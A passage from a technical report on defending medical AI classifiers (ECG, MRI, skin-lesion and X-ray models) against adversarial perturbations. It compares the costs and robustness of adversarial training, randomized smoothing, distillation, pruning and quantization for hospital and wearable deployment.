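| Earlier heart attack | 0.805 | 0.824 | 0.847 |
| Abnormal right ventricle | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.853 |
| All patients | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.868 |

Performance stayed the same on healthy hearts and improved in every diseased group, most for enlarged hearts and those damaged by a heart attack. Searching for harmful fields helped, since random bias fields gave an average of only 0.852. But part of the advantage over noise came from the comparison of edges, since adversarial noise reached 0.856 with the same comparison.

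All of these scores come from ordinary scans, so they don't measure robustness to an attack. The researchers had already used standard software to remove natural bias fields from every image. The improvement therefore probably comes from more varied training images, which discouraged the network from relying on exact brightness. To measure robustness, researchers would have to add new worst-case fields to the test scans and compare the Dice scores of the defended and undefended networks.

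An attacker would have trouble shaping a scanner's magnetic field, so the method is more useful against faulty equipment than against fraud. It does avoid the main drawback of PGD training in the imaging tests, which usually made results on clean scans worse. A follow-up by the same group, *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), combines the bias field with other changes to train on, including pixel noise. A developer has to anticipate each physical change, and combining several reduces the risk of leaving one out.

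### Checking one sensor against another

Another option is to test whether the input is physiologically plausible, without changing the model. Checking a single signal seems not to be enough. The preprint *Beyond Input Stability* tested such checks on ECGs altered by attacks that smooth the signal's amplitude. The AUC for telling altered signals from real ones was between 0.274 and 0.553, so even the best result was little better than chance.

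At the lowest AUC, 0.274, the check usually rated the altered ECG as more natural than the unaltered one. Reversing the check's output would raise the AUC against that attack to 0.726, but an attacker who knew about the reversal could respond by making the signal slightly rougher. According to the preprint, the check fails because these attacks preserve the signal's statistics while corrupting the features the classifier uses.

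The preprint proposes comparing several sensors instead. A watch that records both an ECG and the pulse could check that an electrical beat comes just before each pulse wave. An attacker who injected extra heartbeats into the ECG would then also have to fake a pulse wave after each one. The preprint presents this as an open research problem and reports no test of it.

A test that compares the ECG with the pulse could miss the false heartbeats of Ono and colleagues. They kept the waveform small so that the software would not count extra beats, so the ECG and the pulse would still agree on the number and timing of beats. The test would also have to check whether the beats fit the diagnosis. Premature beats usually arrive early, so a run of "premature" beats exactly on time should raise suspicion, and the ECG alone is enough to detect this.

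Real disease can also make two sensors disagree. A premature beat may pump so little blood that the pulse sensor misses it, and a check that rejected the beat would discard evidence the doctor needs. Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. A heart beating 70 times a minute beats about 100,000 times a day, so a check that wrongly rejected one genuine beat in a thousand would do so about 100 times a day.

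Comparing readings from different sensors helps most when the attacker can reach only one of them. *Beyond Input Stability* also lists tampering with the supply chain and with a device's built-in software among the threats to heart monitors. An attacker who controls the whole watch can make its sensors' readings agree.

*A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* describes a countermeasure that switches a sensor off at secret moments. Any signal that still arrives then must come from another source. This could expose an injected voltage of any shape without predicting the attack or retraining the model. It would miss a patch on a lens, however, because the patch disappears with the rest of the picture when the camera is off.

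## What adversarial training costs in computation

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes about 8 to 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. For a small ECG model or a two-dimensional imaging model, it typically takes hours on one graphics card. The finished network needs no extra computation, because it has the same number of weights as an ordinary one and still runs only once per scan. Models for 3D scans and very large general-purpose models take far more computation to defend, and the faster forms of adversarial training can fail without warning.

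### Counting the passes

In ordinary training, each image needs one forward-backward pass. PGD adds one pass for every attack step, because the gradient changes whenever the image does. With K attack steps and one weight update, the cost is:

passes per image = K + 1

Ten steps therefore take 11 passes, and the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 take 8. Training on clean images as well as altered ones adds one more pass.

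This formula treats all passes as equally expensive, but an attack step is cheaper than a weight update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, made a finer count using forward runs as the unit. Going back through the network to update the weights costs about two forward runs, so ordinary training costs three per image. An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so it costs only two. The ratio of adversarial to ordinary training is then:

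(2K + 3) / 3

| Attack steps (K) | K + 1 | Without unneeded weight gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 21 | 14.3 |

Developers get the lower figure only if their code turns off the weight gradients during the attack. TRADES takes somewhat more computation than plain PGD training because it also runs the clean image through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues measured 27 forward runs per image for TRADES with ten steps, nine times the computation of ordinary training.

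### The skin-lesion benchmark

Neethunath and colleagues trained each of their networks on 2,637 photographs for 50 epochs, or 131,850 image passes. Adversarial training with ten attack steps raises the total to 1,450,350, because each step adds another pass for every image in every epoch.

The researchers rented a single Tesla T4, a modest data-centre graphics card, through Google's Colab Pro service. They don't report training times, but 100 passes a second is a plausible speed for ResNet50 on this card. At that speed, ordinary training would take 22 minutes and adversarial training about four hours.

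The researchers say they trained each network only once because adversarial training takes so much computation. At the same assumed speed, training all five networks would take about 20 hours, and training each one three times would take about 60. That would be a burden for a small research group, but it wouldn't require a data centre.

Testing a defended model can take almost as much computation as training it. By default, AutoAttack's Square Attack runs the model 5,000 times on each image whose classification it fails to change. The defended ConvNeXt withstood the strongest attack on about 487 of the 660 test images, so Square Attack would take about 2.4 million forward passes on those images. Training the network took the equivalent of about 3 million forward passes, if the code skipped the unneeded gradients.

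### Measured training times

In *MedRDF*, Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) timed adversarial training on two medical datasets and compared it with their own defence, which needs no retraining. One dataset has 3,886 chest X-rays showing COVID-19, viral pneumonia or healthy lungs. The other is DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000 with 10,015 skin images, which they used at only 28 by 28 pixels. The table shows training times in hours, and its "ordinary" column gives the times they list for their own defence, which uses an ordinarily trained network.

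| Images and network | Ordinary | PGD | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, ResNet-18 | 0.51 | 1.50 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| X-ray, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 4.17 | 5.57 | 4.57 |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.44 | 1.54 | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 6.03 | 7.47 | 5.14 |

PGD training took between 2.9 and 13.7 times as long as ordinary training. The paper does not give the number of attack steps used in training, but using the same number throughout could not explain such a wide range.

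This is probably partly because ordinary training spent much of its time on work other than running the network. ResNet-50 needs more than twice as much arithmetic as ResNet-18, yet ordinary training took about as long for both. The graphics card may have sat idle while images loaded. An attack reuses an image that is already on the card, so loading time does not grow with the number of attack steps. If loading took 80% of ordinary training time, ten-step PGD would multiply only the other 20% by 11, and training would take 0.8 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 times as long.

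By the same arithmetic, a study could report an overhead of only 1.5 times for ten-step PGD if running the network took 5% of the original training time, or if the developer used adversarial examples for 5% of the training. An overhead figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the number of steps, the share of adversarial batches and what the baseline time includes.

The longest run in the table may have produced a useless model. On the skin images, the TRADES-trained ResNet-50 scored 66.9% without an attack and 66.7% or 66.8% under every attack. About 67% of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so a model that labelled every image an ordinary mole would get almost the same scores. A developer who checked for this after a few epochs could avoid most of a seven-hour run.

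### What multiplies the cost

Training on three-dimensional scans takes much more computation than training on 2D images, even without an attack. A volume of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels has 42 times as many positions as a 224-by-224 image, and a 3D filter three voxels wide needs three times as many calculations at each position as the equivalent 2D filter. With the same number of filters, one pass over the volume therefore takes about as much computation as 125 passes over the image. Ten-step PGD raises this to the equivalent of 1,375 ordinary image passes for every volume in every epoch. Large volumes also fill a graphics card's memory, so a developer may need several cards to train at a reasonable batch size.

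Adversarial training takes more computation for foundation models because they have more weights. If each image-question pair used 500 tokens (the pieces these models split their input into), a single epoch with ten-step PGD on Pramana and colleagues' four-billion-weight vision-language model would take more than 300 times as much computation as the entire ResNet50 skin-lesion run. A hospital would probably need several high-end GPUs.

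Searching for good settings multiplies the computation again. A developer who tries four perturbation budgets and trains three models at each needs 12 runs. With ten attack steps, these take 132 times as much computation as one ordinary run. Skipping the search is risky because, in the ECG results earlier in this report, some of the perturbation budgets used in training produced models that did worse than undefended ones under smooth changes.

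### How robust accuracy grows with computation

More computation does buy more robustness, at least on ordinary photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, varying the size of the network and the number and quality of the training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used millions of artificial ones from image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which in its simplest form is:

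L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Adding weights shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither reduces E. Their networks needed about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. With ten times as much computation, it was best to make both the network and the training set a little over three times as large.

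This let them find wasted computation in earlier work. The previous best method, from 2023, used a network with 267 million weights and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%. Their best network used more computation and reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Training it on 500 million images took over 10²¹ operations, roughly 40,000 times as many as the ResNet50 skin-lesion run. These were the best results in 2024, and later methods may have changed the trade-off.

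The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. It limits robust accuracy to about 90%, however much computation a developer uses. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, which the researchers equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards. They conclude that progress depends on better training methods and network designs, since relying on more computation alone would be impractical.

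Some of the remaining errors may come from the altered images rather than the network. Three members of the research team reviewed the 2,629 altered test images that the best network got wrong. Partly using GPT-4's answers, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. In some, the attack had made the image look like a different object. Excluding these 727 images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Three reviewers are a small sample, and they were not independent, but the result supports the earlier concern that an attack can erase a faint lesion and leave the label unchanged. The researchers also saw early signs that attacks during training produce such images, in which case part of the extra computation trains the network on wrong labels.

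It is unclear how far the scaling results apply to medicine. Hospitals rarely have millions of labelled scans, and a generator that makes realistic artificial scans might still leave out rare signs of disease or put them in the wrong place. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, poorer artificial images raised the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, so training on a bad generator's images would be a poor use of computation.

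### Does it require cloud computing?

Researchers who propose other defences often say that adversarial training takes too much computation. Jia and Liao, for example, call its computational burden "prohibitive" in their paper on CPR, but they don't measure the training time of any method. The baseline they describe this way was a small network, a ResNet-18 for ECGs.

A rough count suggests that a single card could easily train such a model. PTB-XL has about 21,800 recordings, and Jia and Liao used 80% of them for training. With 50 epochs and ten attack steps, adversarial training would take about 9.6 million passes. That is nearly seven times the number in the skin-lesion example, but each pass should take less computation. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads and 500 readings a second has 60,000 values, compared with 150,528 in a colour image, and a filter three readings wide covers three positions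 instead of the nine in a 3-by-3 image filter.

Ma and Liang's ECG training on CPSC2018 took a similar number of passes, just under 8 million. Each pass required more computation because the recordings were much longer.

CPR also requires adversarial examples during training, because its loss compares the heartbeat code of each recording with the code of a version altered by a one-step attack. It also needs two encoders and a decoder. It may still take less computation than adversarial training with ten-step PGD, but the difference is likely to be only a factor of a few, and adversarial training gave clearly better results under attack in the CPR paper's own comparison.

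Adversarial training therefore doesn't require cloud-scale computing for small ECG models and most 2D imaging models. Neethunath and colleagues rented their card from a cloud service, but a hospital could buy a comparable one and keep its patients' data on site. Training on 3D scans and adapting large vision-language models come closer to requiring cloud-scale computing, and matching the best results on ordinary photographs does require it.

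Adversarial training can still indirectly make a model slower to run. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks lose less clean accuracy, so a developer may choose a larger network than an undefended model would need. Extra training can offset some of this slowdown by making a smaller network sufficient. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula implies that a network half the size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, provided the developer has enough additional images.

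### Cheaper training and sudden collapse

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer attack steps. Using seven steps instead of ten cuts it by about a quarter. Using only one cuts it by about four fifths, but the network may then learn to defeat the attack without becoming resistant to small changes.

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes the gradients for the weights and the image in a single backward pass through the network. It uses the first to update the weights and the second to alter the image, then repeats this several times on the same batch. To keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training, the developer divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats. With eight repeats, for example, the training covers the data about six times instead of 50.

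This has two drawbacks. The weights change between repeats, so each change to the image comes from a slightly outdated version of the network. Repeated updates on one batch can also fit the weights too closely to that batch, which limits how many repeats are practical. The method provides several attack steps for the computation of one, but the attack is weaker than PGD with the same number of steps against fixed weights.

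"Fast" adversarial training keeps the normal training loop but replaces PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. It takes two passes per image, so the skin-lesion run would need 263,700 passes instead of 1.45 million, or 44 minutes instead of four hours at 100 passes a second. The random start also helps the network learn to resist PGD.

The danger is a sudden collapse called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD rises for many epochs and then falls to nearly zero, sometimes within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. The resulting network resists only the attack used in its training, like the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Because the training loss keeps improving, a developer who watches only that would miss the collapse.

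Regular testing with PGD can catch the collapse. Running ten steps on 100 held-back images after each epoch would add 1,000 passes to the 5,274 that one epoch of fast training takes on the skin-lesion data. If accuracy under PGD suddenly drops, the developer can return to the last good weights and either stop training or switch to a multi-step attack. The collapse should be less likely at small budgets such as 2/255, which medical developers often use. Fast training may therefore suit them better than it suits researchers who work at 8/255, but this needs testing on medical data, with AutoAttack as well as PGD.

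Another option is to train normally and add the attack only during fine-tuning. This can save a great deal of computation when the starting network is public, because the developer only has to run the fine-tuning. Training on ImageNet for 90 epochs takes about 115 million image passes. Fine-tuning the result on the skin-lesion photographs with ten-step PGD adds 1.45 million, about 1% of the total.

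A network that is adversarially trained only during fine-tuning starts with any fragile features it learned from ordinary photographs, and fine-tuning on a few thousand scans may not remove them all. Work by Hendrycks and colleagues suggests that adversarial training during both pretraining and fine-tuning gives more robustness. If the provider of a public network did the adversarial pretraining once, every hospital that used the network could benefit without repeating that computation.

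### Training on selected patients

Developers can also save computation by training on fewer patients. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested this on anomaly detectors, which screen measurements for signs of an attack before the measurements reach the diagnostic model. The diagnostic model stays undefended, so the method complements adversarial training but does not replace it.

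ROAST first attacks each patient's data and scores how strongly the attack changes the measurements. It then divides the patients into two groups based on the pattern of their scores over time, and trains the detector on a mixture of normal and adversarial data from only the group that the attack affects less. The idea is that patients with very irregular measurements make the detector too tolerant. In one of the datasets, which covers 12 people with type 1 diabetes, some patients had high glucose readings so often that a forged high reading did not stand out.

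The researchers tested the method on that dataset and on two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC and PhysioNet CinC, using a workstation with two consumer graphics cards. Selecting patients reduced detector training time by an average of 88.3%. For one type of detector on MIMIC, training time fell from 5.4 hours to 46 seconds.

This figure leaves out the time spent selecting the patients, which the paper reports separately for each patient. Multiplying those times by the number of patients gives the one-time selection times below. The last two columns show how many times a developer would have to train each detector before the time saved made up for the selection time. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal data, while MAD-GAN is a neural network.

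| Dataset | Patients | Selection cost | Break-even, one-class SVM | Break-even, MAD-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (OhioT1DM) | 12 | 5.1 hours | 42 trainings | 14 trainings |
| MIMIC | 13,000 | 10.7 hours | 2 trainings | 4 trainings |
| PhysioNet CinC | 40,336 | 40.5 hours | 3 trainings | 121 trainings |

The method therefore takes more time than it saves if the developer trains the detector only once. It could save time overall for a detector that needs frequent retraining, as long as the selection of patients stays valid. Elnawawy and colleagues note that the selection may need updating as patients or attacks change, which would mean repeating the initial computation.

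The gains in detection were also uneven. The share of attacks that the detectors caught rose by an average of 16.2% in relative terms under a black-box attack and by 3.93% under FGSM. Under PGD, they caught 0.62 of attacks, slightly less than the 0.65 caught by detectors trained on normal and adversarial data from all patients. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, so an attacker who knew about it could probably escape detection more often.

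The same idea might reduce the computation needed for adversarial training of a diagnostic model. Using only a fifth of the patients would reduce ten-step PGD from 11 times the computation of ordinary training to 2.2 times. But leaving unusual patients out of training could make the model miss the cases where a second opinion matters most.

### Defences that add time to each diagnosis

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of a scan, moves the extra computation from training to use because the network has to run once for every copy. A small adversarial change has little effect on the vote because the noise is much larger. Developers usually also train the network on noisy images, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

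In the standard form of the method, with Gaussian noise, the vote can come with a proof. If the network gives the same answer for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change with an L2 norm below this radius can alter the result:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The software can only estimate p from a limited number of copies. If the model classifies all of 100 copies the same way, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If it classifies all of 10,000 the same way, the radius is 3.2σ, so a hundred times as much computation only roughly doubles the guaranteed radius.

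Even the larger radius is small compared with the changes used in the imaging tests. With noise that is already heavy (σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale), the radius is 0.8, too small to cover a 4/255 change across a whole colour image (about 6.1). Smoothing may resist many such changes in practice, but an adversarially trained network may too, and it needs only one run.

MedRDF applies a similar vote to a network that a hospital already uses, without retraining it. Ordinary networks are often inaccurate on very noisy images. On the chest X-rays, Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18's vote to 28.8% even without an attack. MedRDF therefore cleans each noisy copy with a simple filter before the network classifies it. With a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, the accuracy was 94.2%. For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues instead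 used noise that turns random pixels black or white.

The table shows how the number of copies affected that version on the X-rays. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

| Copies | Clean accuracy | PGD, 7 steps | C&W | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.2% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 91.2% | 93.2% | 90.4% | 3.8 s |
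| 100,000 | 91.4% | 93.2% | 90.0% | 87.6 s |

The researchers chose 10,000 copies, which took 3.8 seconds per X-ray, but 100 copies gave nearly the same accuracy in 0.1 seconds. Either delay hardly matters for a chest X-ray. Delays matter more for continuous monitoring, and Jia and Liao describe smoothing as too slow for this. If an ECG took as long as an X-ray, one graphics card using 100 copies per recording could check a new ten-second recording from each of 100 patients without falling behind. With 10,000 copies, it could keep up with only two patients. Whether smoothing is too slow therefore depends mainly on the number of copies, which Jia and Liao do not give.

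Over time, voting can also use more computation than adversarial training. PGD training added about one hour to training the ResNet-18 on X-rays. At 3.8 seconds per X-ray, MedRDF would use an extra hour after about 940 patients, which a busy hospital could see within a week or two. With 100 copies, it would reach an hour after about 36,000 patients.

MedRDF appears far more robust than adversarial training in the researchers' comparison, with 89.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD against 65.0% for the PGD-trained network. But they built the white-box attacks against the original network, without MedRDF's noise, filter or vote. An attacker who knew about the defence could average the gradient over many noisy copies and look for a change that survives the filter. Accuracy in the table is also higher under PGD than on clean images, which is a warning sign. The PGD-trained network has no extra steps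 for the attack to leave out, so its score is more reliable.

Unlike adversarial training, the vote gives a warning when its result is close. MedRDF calculates the lead of the most common answer over the second most common, as a share of all copies, and multiplies it by the number of possible diagnoses. With three diagnoses, the researchers treat a score below 1, or a lead of less than a third of the copies, as a reason for a doctor to look again. For a ResNet-50 under the C&W attack, the vote was wrong on 8.6% of X-rays, and the score flagged errors amounting to 7.8% of all X-rays. It also flagged 1.0% of X-rays that the vote had classified correctly. A hospital that cannot retrain a supplier's model could still use this check because it requires only the model's answers, but its value against an attacker who targets the vote is unknown.

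## Robust models on wearables and other small devices

A developer can adversarially train a network in a data centre and then install it on a watch or bedside monitor, where it needs no more computation than an undefended network of the same size. Robustness is hard to keep, however, because a wearable has room only for a small or compressed network, and later training on the patient's own recordings can undo the adversarial training. In tests on ordinary photographs, some compressed networks kept almost all of their robust accuracy while others lost more than a third of it. Few tests have used medical data, and several of those used weak or poorly described attacks.

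Adversarial training suits small devices better than defences that add computation to every diagnosis. *TinyML Security* (2024), a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, calls training-based defences the most realistic choice, because methods that clean the input often take more computation than these chips can spare. There is little research on the subject. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on the security of models that run on devices in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but the reviewers matched none of the defence papers to these attacks.

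### Small networks before and after adversarial training

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain five-layer network with four ResNets of different depths. The tasks were to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma among skin lesions, and three diseases on cross-sectional retinal scans. After ordinary training, every network had a clean accuracy of at least 95% on every task.

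The table shows percent accuracy under 20-step PGD. The number in each heading is the test budget, apparently in brightness levels, since a budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would let the attacker replace the whole image. The researchers adversarially trained only the ResNets.

| Network | X-ray, ordinary (1) | X-ray, defended (10) | Skin, ordinary (0.1) | Skin, defended (1) | Retina, ordinary (2) | Retina, defended (4) |
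|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer | 88.37 | – | 92.63 | – | 78.35 | – |
| ResNet-8 | 15.07 | 82.14 | 53.30 | 82.37 | 55.85 | 47.28 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.10 | 74.05 | 38.17 | 74.49 | 35.23 | 62.56 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.43 | 72.96 | 41.83 | 80.01 | 37.98 | 57.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 61.11 | 43.63 | 74.92 | 36.13 | 67.95 |

With ordinary training, the five-layer network was by far the most robust. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore advise hospitals that cannot defend their models to choose the smallest model that is accurate enough. This advice seems to conflict with the skin-lesion benchmark of Neethunath and colleagues, where adversarial training left MobileNetV2 at 0.15% and EfficientNet-B2 at 7.42% under the strongest attack.

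The two findings concern different properties. A network's inherent robustness is its accuracy under attack after ordinary training. A simple network may score well because its simple boundary between the classes happens to lie far from most images. Adversarial training requires a more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent, so a simple network can start out fairly robust and still gain little from the training.

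The retinal scans show this within a single study. ResNet-8 was the most robust of the four ResNets after ordinary training but the least robust after adversarial training. On X-rays and skin lesions, it was the most robust after both. The retinal task may need more capacity because it has four classes rather than two. Chance could also have played a part, because the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on clean retinal scans ranged from 62.77% to 88.67% with no clear relation to depth.

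Several details limit how far a developer can rely on the advice to choose a small model. The skin results for undefended networks come from an attack that changes pixels by a tenth of a brightness level. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store so small a change, so saving the image would erase the attack. The benchmark allowed changes 40 times as large. The five-layer network has few layers but about 8.5 million weights, more than twice as many as MobileNetV2, because its layers have up to 512 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Nobody adversarially trained this network, so how much it could gain from the training is unknown.

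Adversarial training does work for some mobile designs. In tests by Li and colleagues, small networks, including MobileNetV2, gained almost as much from it as larger ones, though only against a mild attack. A developer choosing a network for a wearable should adversarially train each candidate and compare the results, because robustness after ordinary training does not reliably predict robustness after adversarial training.

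### Robust distillation

Robust distillation adds adversarial examples to ordinary distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one. Wong, Nerbonne and Zhang (2023), in *Ultra-Efficient Edge Cardiac Disease Detection Towards Real-Time Precision Health*, used it to shrink an ECG model. The method has four steps:

1. Train the large network, called the teacher, on clean recordings.
2. Attack the small network, called the student, to find an altered recording x′ that raises its loss.
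3. Give the teacher the clean recording x and the student the altered one, and penalize the student for any difference between their outputs.
4. Add the student's usual loss on the clean recording, and update only the student's weights.

The loss is:

L = α · τ² · D(S(x′), T(x)) + (1 − α) · CE(S(x), y)

S and T are the outputs of the student and the teacher, D measures the difference between them, and α sets how much that difference counts. In the first term, the networks' raw scores are divided by the temperature τ before being converted to probabilities, which softens the probabilities. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 give about 95%, 5% and 1% at a temperature of 1, but 57%, 27% and 16% at a temperature of 4. The softer probabilities give the student more information about which wrong answers the teacher scores higher. Softening also shrinks the gradients, which the factor τ² offsets.

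The teacher does not have to be robust because it receives only clean recordings. The student learns to match the teacher's output for the clean recording even when an attacker has altered the student's input.

Wong and colleagues used a teacher with 214,277 weights to train a student with 4,756, about 45 times fewer. With 8-bit weights, the student would take up less than 5 kilobytes. The team tested it on MIT-BIH heartbeats in five classes, using a white-box attack with a budget of 0.03. Accuracy under attack was 96.0%, but most heartbeats in this collection are normal, so averages over the classes are more informative. Average recall was 0.716 and average F1 was 0.734. A classifier that called every beat normal would have an average recall of 0.2, so the student was clearly useful under this attack, though on average, it missed about 28% of the beats in each class.

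The strength of the attack is unclear because the paper doesn't give the algorithm or the number of steps. A single-step attack would make the model look more robust than it is. The researchers also kept only 23 of the 48 recordings after checking for noise, whereas a wearable has to handle noise all day. They expect the student to fit easily on an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, but did not run it on one. They also did not compare it with a student trained adversarially without a teacher, which would show how much the teacher helped.

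In *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, Yenumala, Zhang and Lo tested adversarial training and distillation separately but not together, with edge devices in mind. They used only the FGSM attack, in both training and testing, and their images were 28 by 28 pixels before being slightly enlarged. The largest attack budget in testing was 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels.

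Their most striking result is on breast ultrasound, where adversarial training raised MobileNetV2's accuracy at that budget from 44.87% to 74.36%. But about 73% of the training images are normal or benign. If the 156 test images have the same mix, a model that called every image benign would get 114 right, compared with 116 for the adversarially trained network. The retinal scans are better evidence that adversarial training can help a mobile network. MobileNetV2's accuracy on them rose from 29.54% to 48.50%, while a model that gave every scan the same label would score about 25% if the four classes were equally common.

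Distillation seemed to work even better on the retinal scans. A small student model distilled from DenseNet121 scored 78.69% on clean images and 77.13% under the strongest FGSM attack, although it had trained on no adversarial examples. Such a small drop is suspicious because distillation may have masked the student's gradients, which would defeat FGSM without making the model robust. Carlini and Wagner broke an earlier defence based on distillation by designing attacks that got round its gradient masking. Testing the student with AutoAttack would show whether its robustness is real.

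### Pruning a robust network

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing the weights that matter least. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, point out that pruning is harder for a network defended against adversarial attacks, because its decision boundary is more complicated and needs the capacity that pruning reduces.

Piras and colleagues found 26 methods for pruning a network while keeping its robustness. Only nine had originally been tested with AutoAttack, so they ran it on every method they could get to work. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, as the share of removed weights grows.

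| Method | Training after pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Adversarial | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| RADMM | Adversarial | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| PwoA | Distillation | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |

HARP scores each weight by how much it contributes to robustness and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Its robust accuracy did not fall as the share of weights removed rose from 90% to 99%, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 83%. PwoA was as robust as HARP with 90% of weights removed, but lost more than a third of its robust accuracy by 99%.

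RADMM and PwoA choose weights in much the same way, but RADMM fine-tunes the pruned network on adversarial examples, while PwoA trains it to imitate the robust original. As pruning increased from 90% to 99%, RADMM lost 6.5 points and PwoA lost 16.4. This suggests that developers should keep using adversarial examples when they fine-tune a pruned network, although the two methods may differ in other ways that affect the result.

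Removing scattered weights saves storage, but many simple chips still multiply by the resulting zeros. To save computation on these chips, a developer has to remove whole filters, which usually reduces robustness more. The best method for this, TwinRep, kept 44.30% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% pruning, while PwoA fell to 28.56%. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on medical images, where defended networks often have less accuracy to lose.

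### Rounding to 8 bits

Most microcontrollers run networks with 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. Converting a network to this form, called quantization, can erase small changes in a layer's values and enlarge bigger ones. If the values run from −4 to 4, they are rounded to steps about 0.03 wide (the range divided by 255). Rounding will usually erase a change of 0.01, but it may turn a change of 0.02 into a full step, which is half again as large.

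Quantization can make an undefended network look robust. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) quantized three image networks for microcontrollers and attacked them. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with a budget of about 0.01 reduced the 32-bit network's accuracy from 88.30% to 6.10% but left the 8-bit version's at 82.30%. The 8-bit network's accuracy fell to 29.90% when it was attacked with adversarial examples built on the 32-bit network.

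Most of the apparent robustness was therefore gradient masking. Square Attack does not use gradients, but it depends on measuring whether a trial change raises the error, and rounding often hides this. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients from small changes to the input, 88.18% of the values were zero for the 8-bit network and 70.20% for the 32-bit one.

An attacker could exploit this by buying the same watch and copying the network from its memory. Manufacturers try to isolate models from the rest of the device, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite many studies that got past such protection. After copying the network, the attacker can convert its weights back to 32-bit numbers, run PGD on that version and use the resulting adversarial examples against the watch. A manufacturer should report accuracy under this attack as well as under direct ones.

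The evidence is more encouraging for networks that have had adversarial training. Costa and Pinto tested three networks, none of them medical, and found that training-based defences generally moved the decision boundary further from the images and that this gain survived quantization. They add that these defences still need work to resist adversarial examples carried over from the 32-bit version. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) also cautions that Costa and Pinto applied existing attacks directly and did not consider weaknesses specific to the hardware.

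### Updating a model on the patient's own data

A manufacturer might want a watch to adapt to its wearer, whose normal heartbeat may be unlike those in the model's training data. The simplest way is to fine-tune the network on the wearer's clean recordings. This can erode the network's robustness, because the ordinary loss does not discourage it from relearning fragile features. In the closest medical evidence, the vision-language model of Pramana and colleagues became much less accurate under PGD after ordinary medical fine-tuning. That model had not been adversarially trained, however, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen to one that had.

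Continuing the adversarial training on the watch would avoid this, but training takes much more memory than running the model. When running a network, the chip can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. During training, it has to keep these outputs to compute the gradients. Suppose an ECG network has eight layers, each of which turns a heartbeat into 32 channels of 320 values. Running it with 8-bit numbers takes about 20 kilobytes, enough for one layer's input and output. Storing all eight outputs as 32-bit numbers takes 328 kilobytes. The microcontroller on Costa and Pinto's test board has 256 kilobytes of working memory, so training on a single heartbeat would not fit.

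PGD adds little to the memory needed for training because each attack step can reuse the same memory, but it multiplies the time and energy. Costa and Pinto cite an accelerator for low-power devices that runs a network 3,200 times a second on 12.2 milliwatts, or about 3.8 microjoules per run. With ten attack steps, each training example takes as much computation as 23 forward runs. At that rate, ten passes over 1,000 heartbeats would take 72 seconds and use less than one of the roughly 3,600 joules in a small watch battery.

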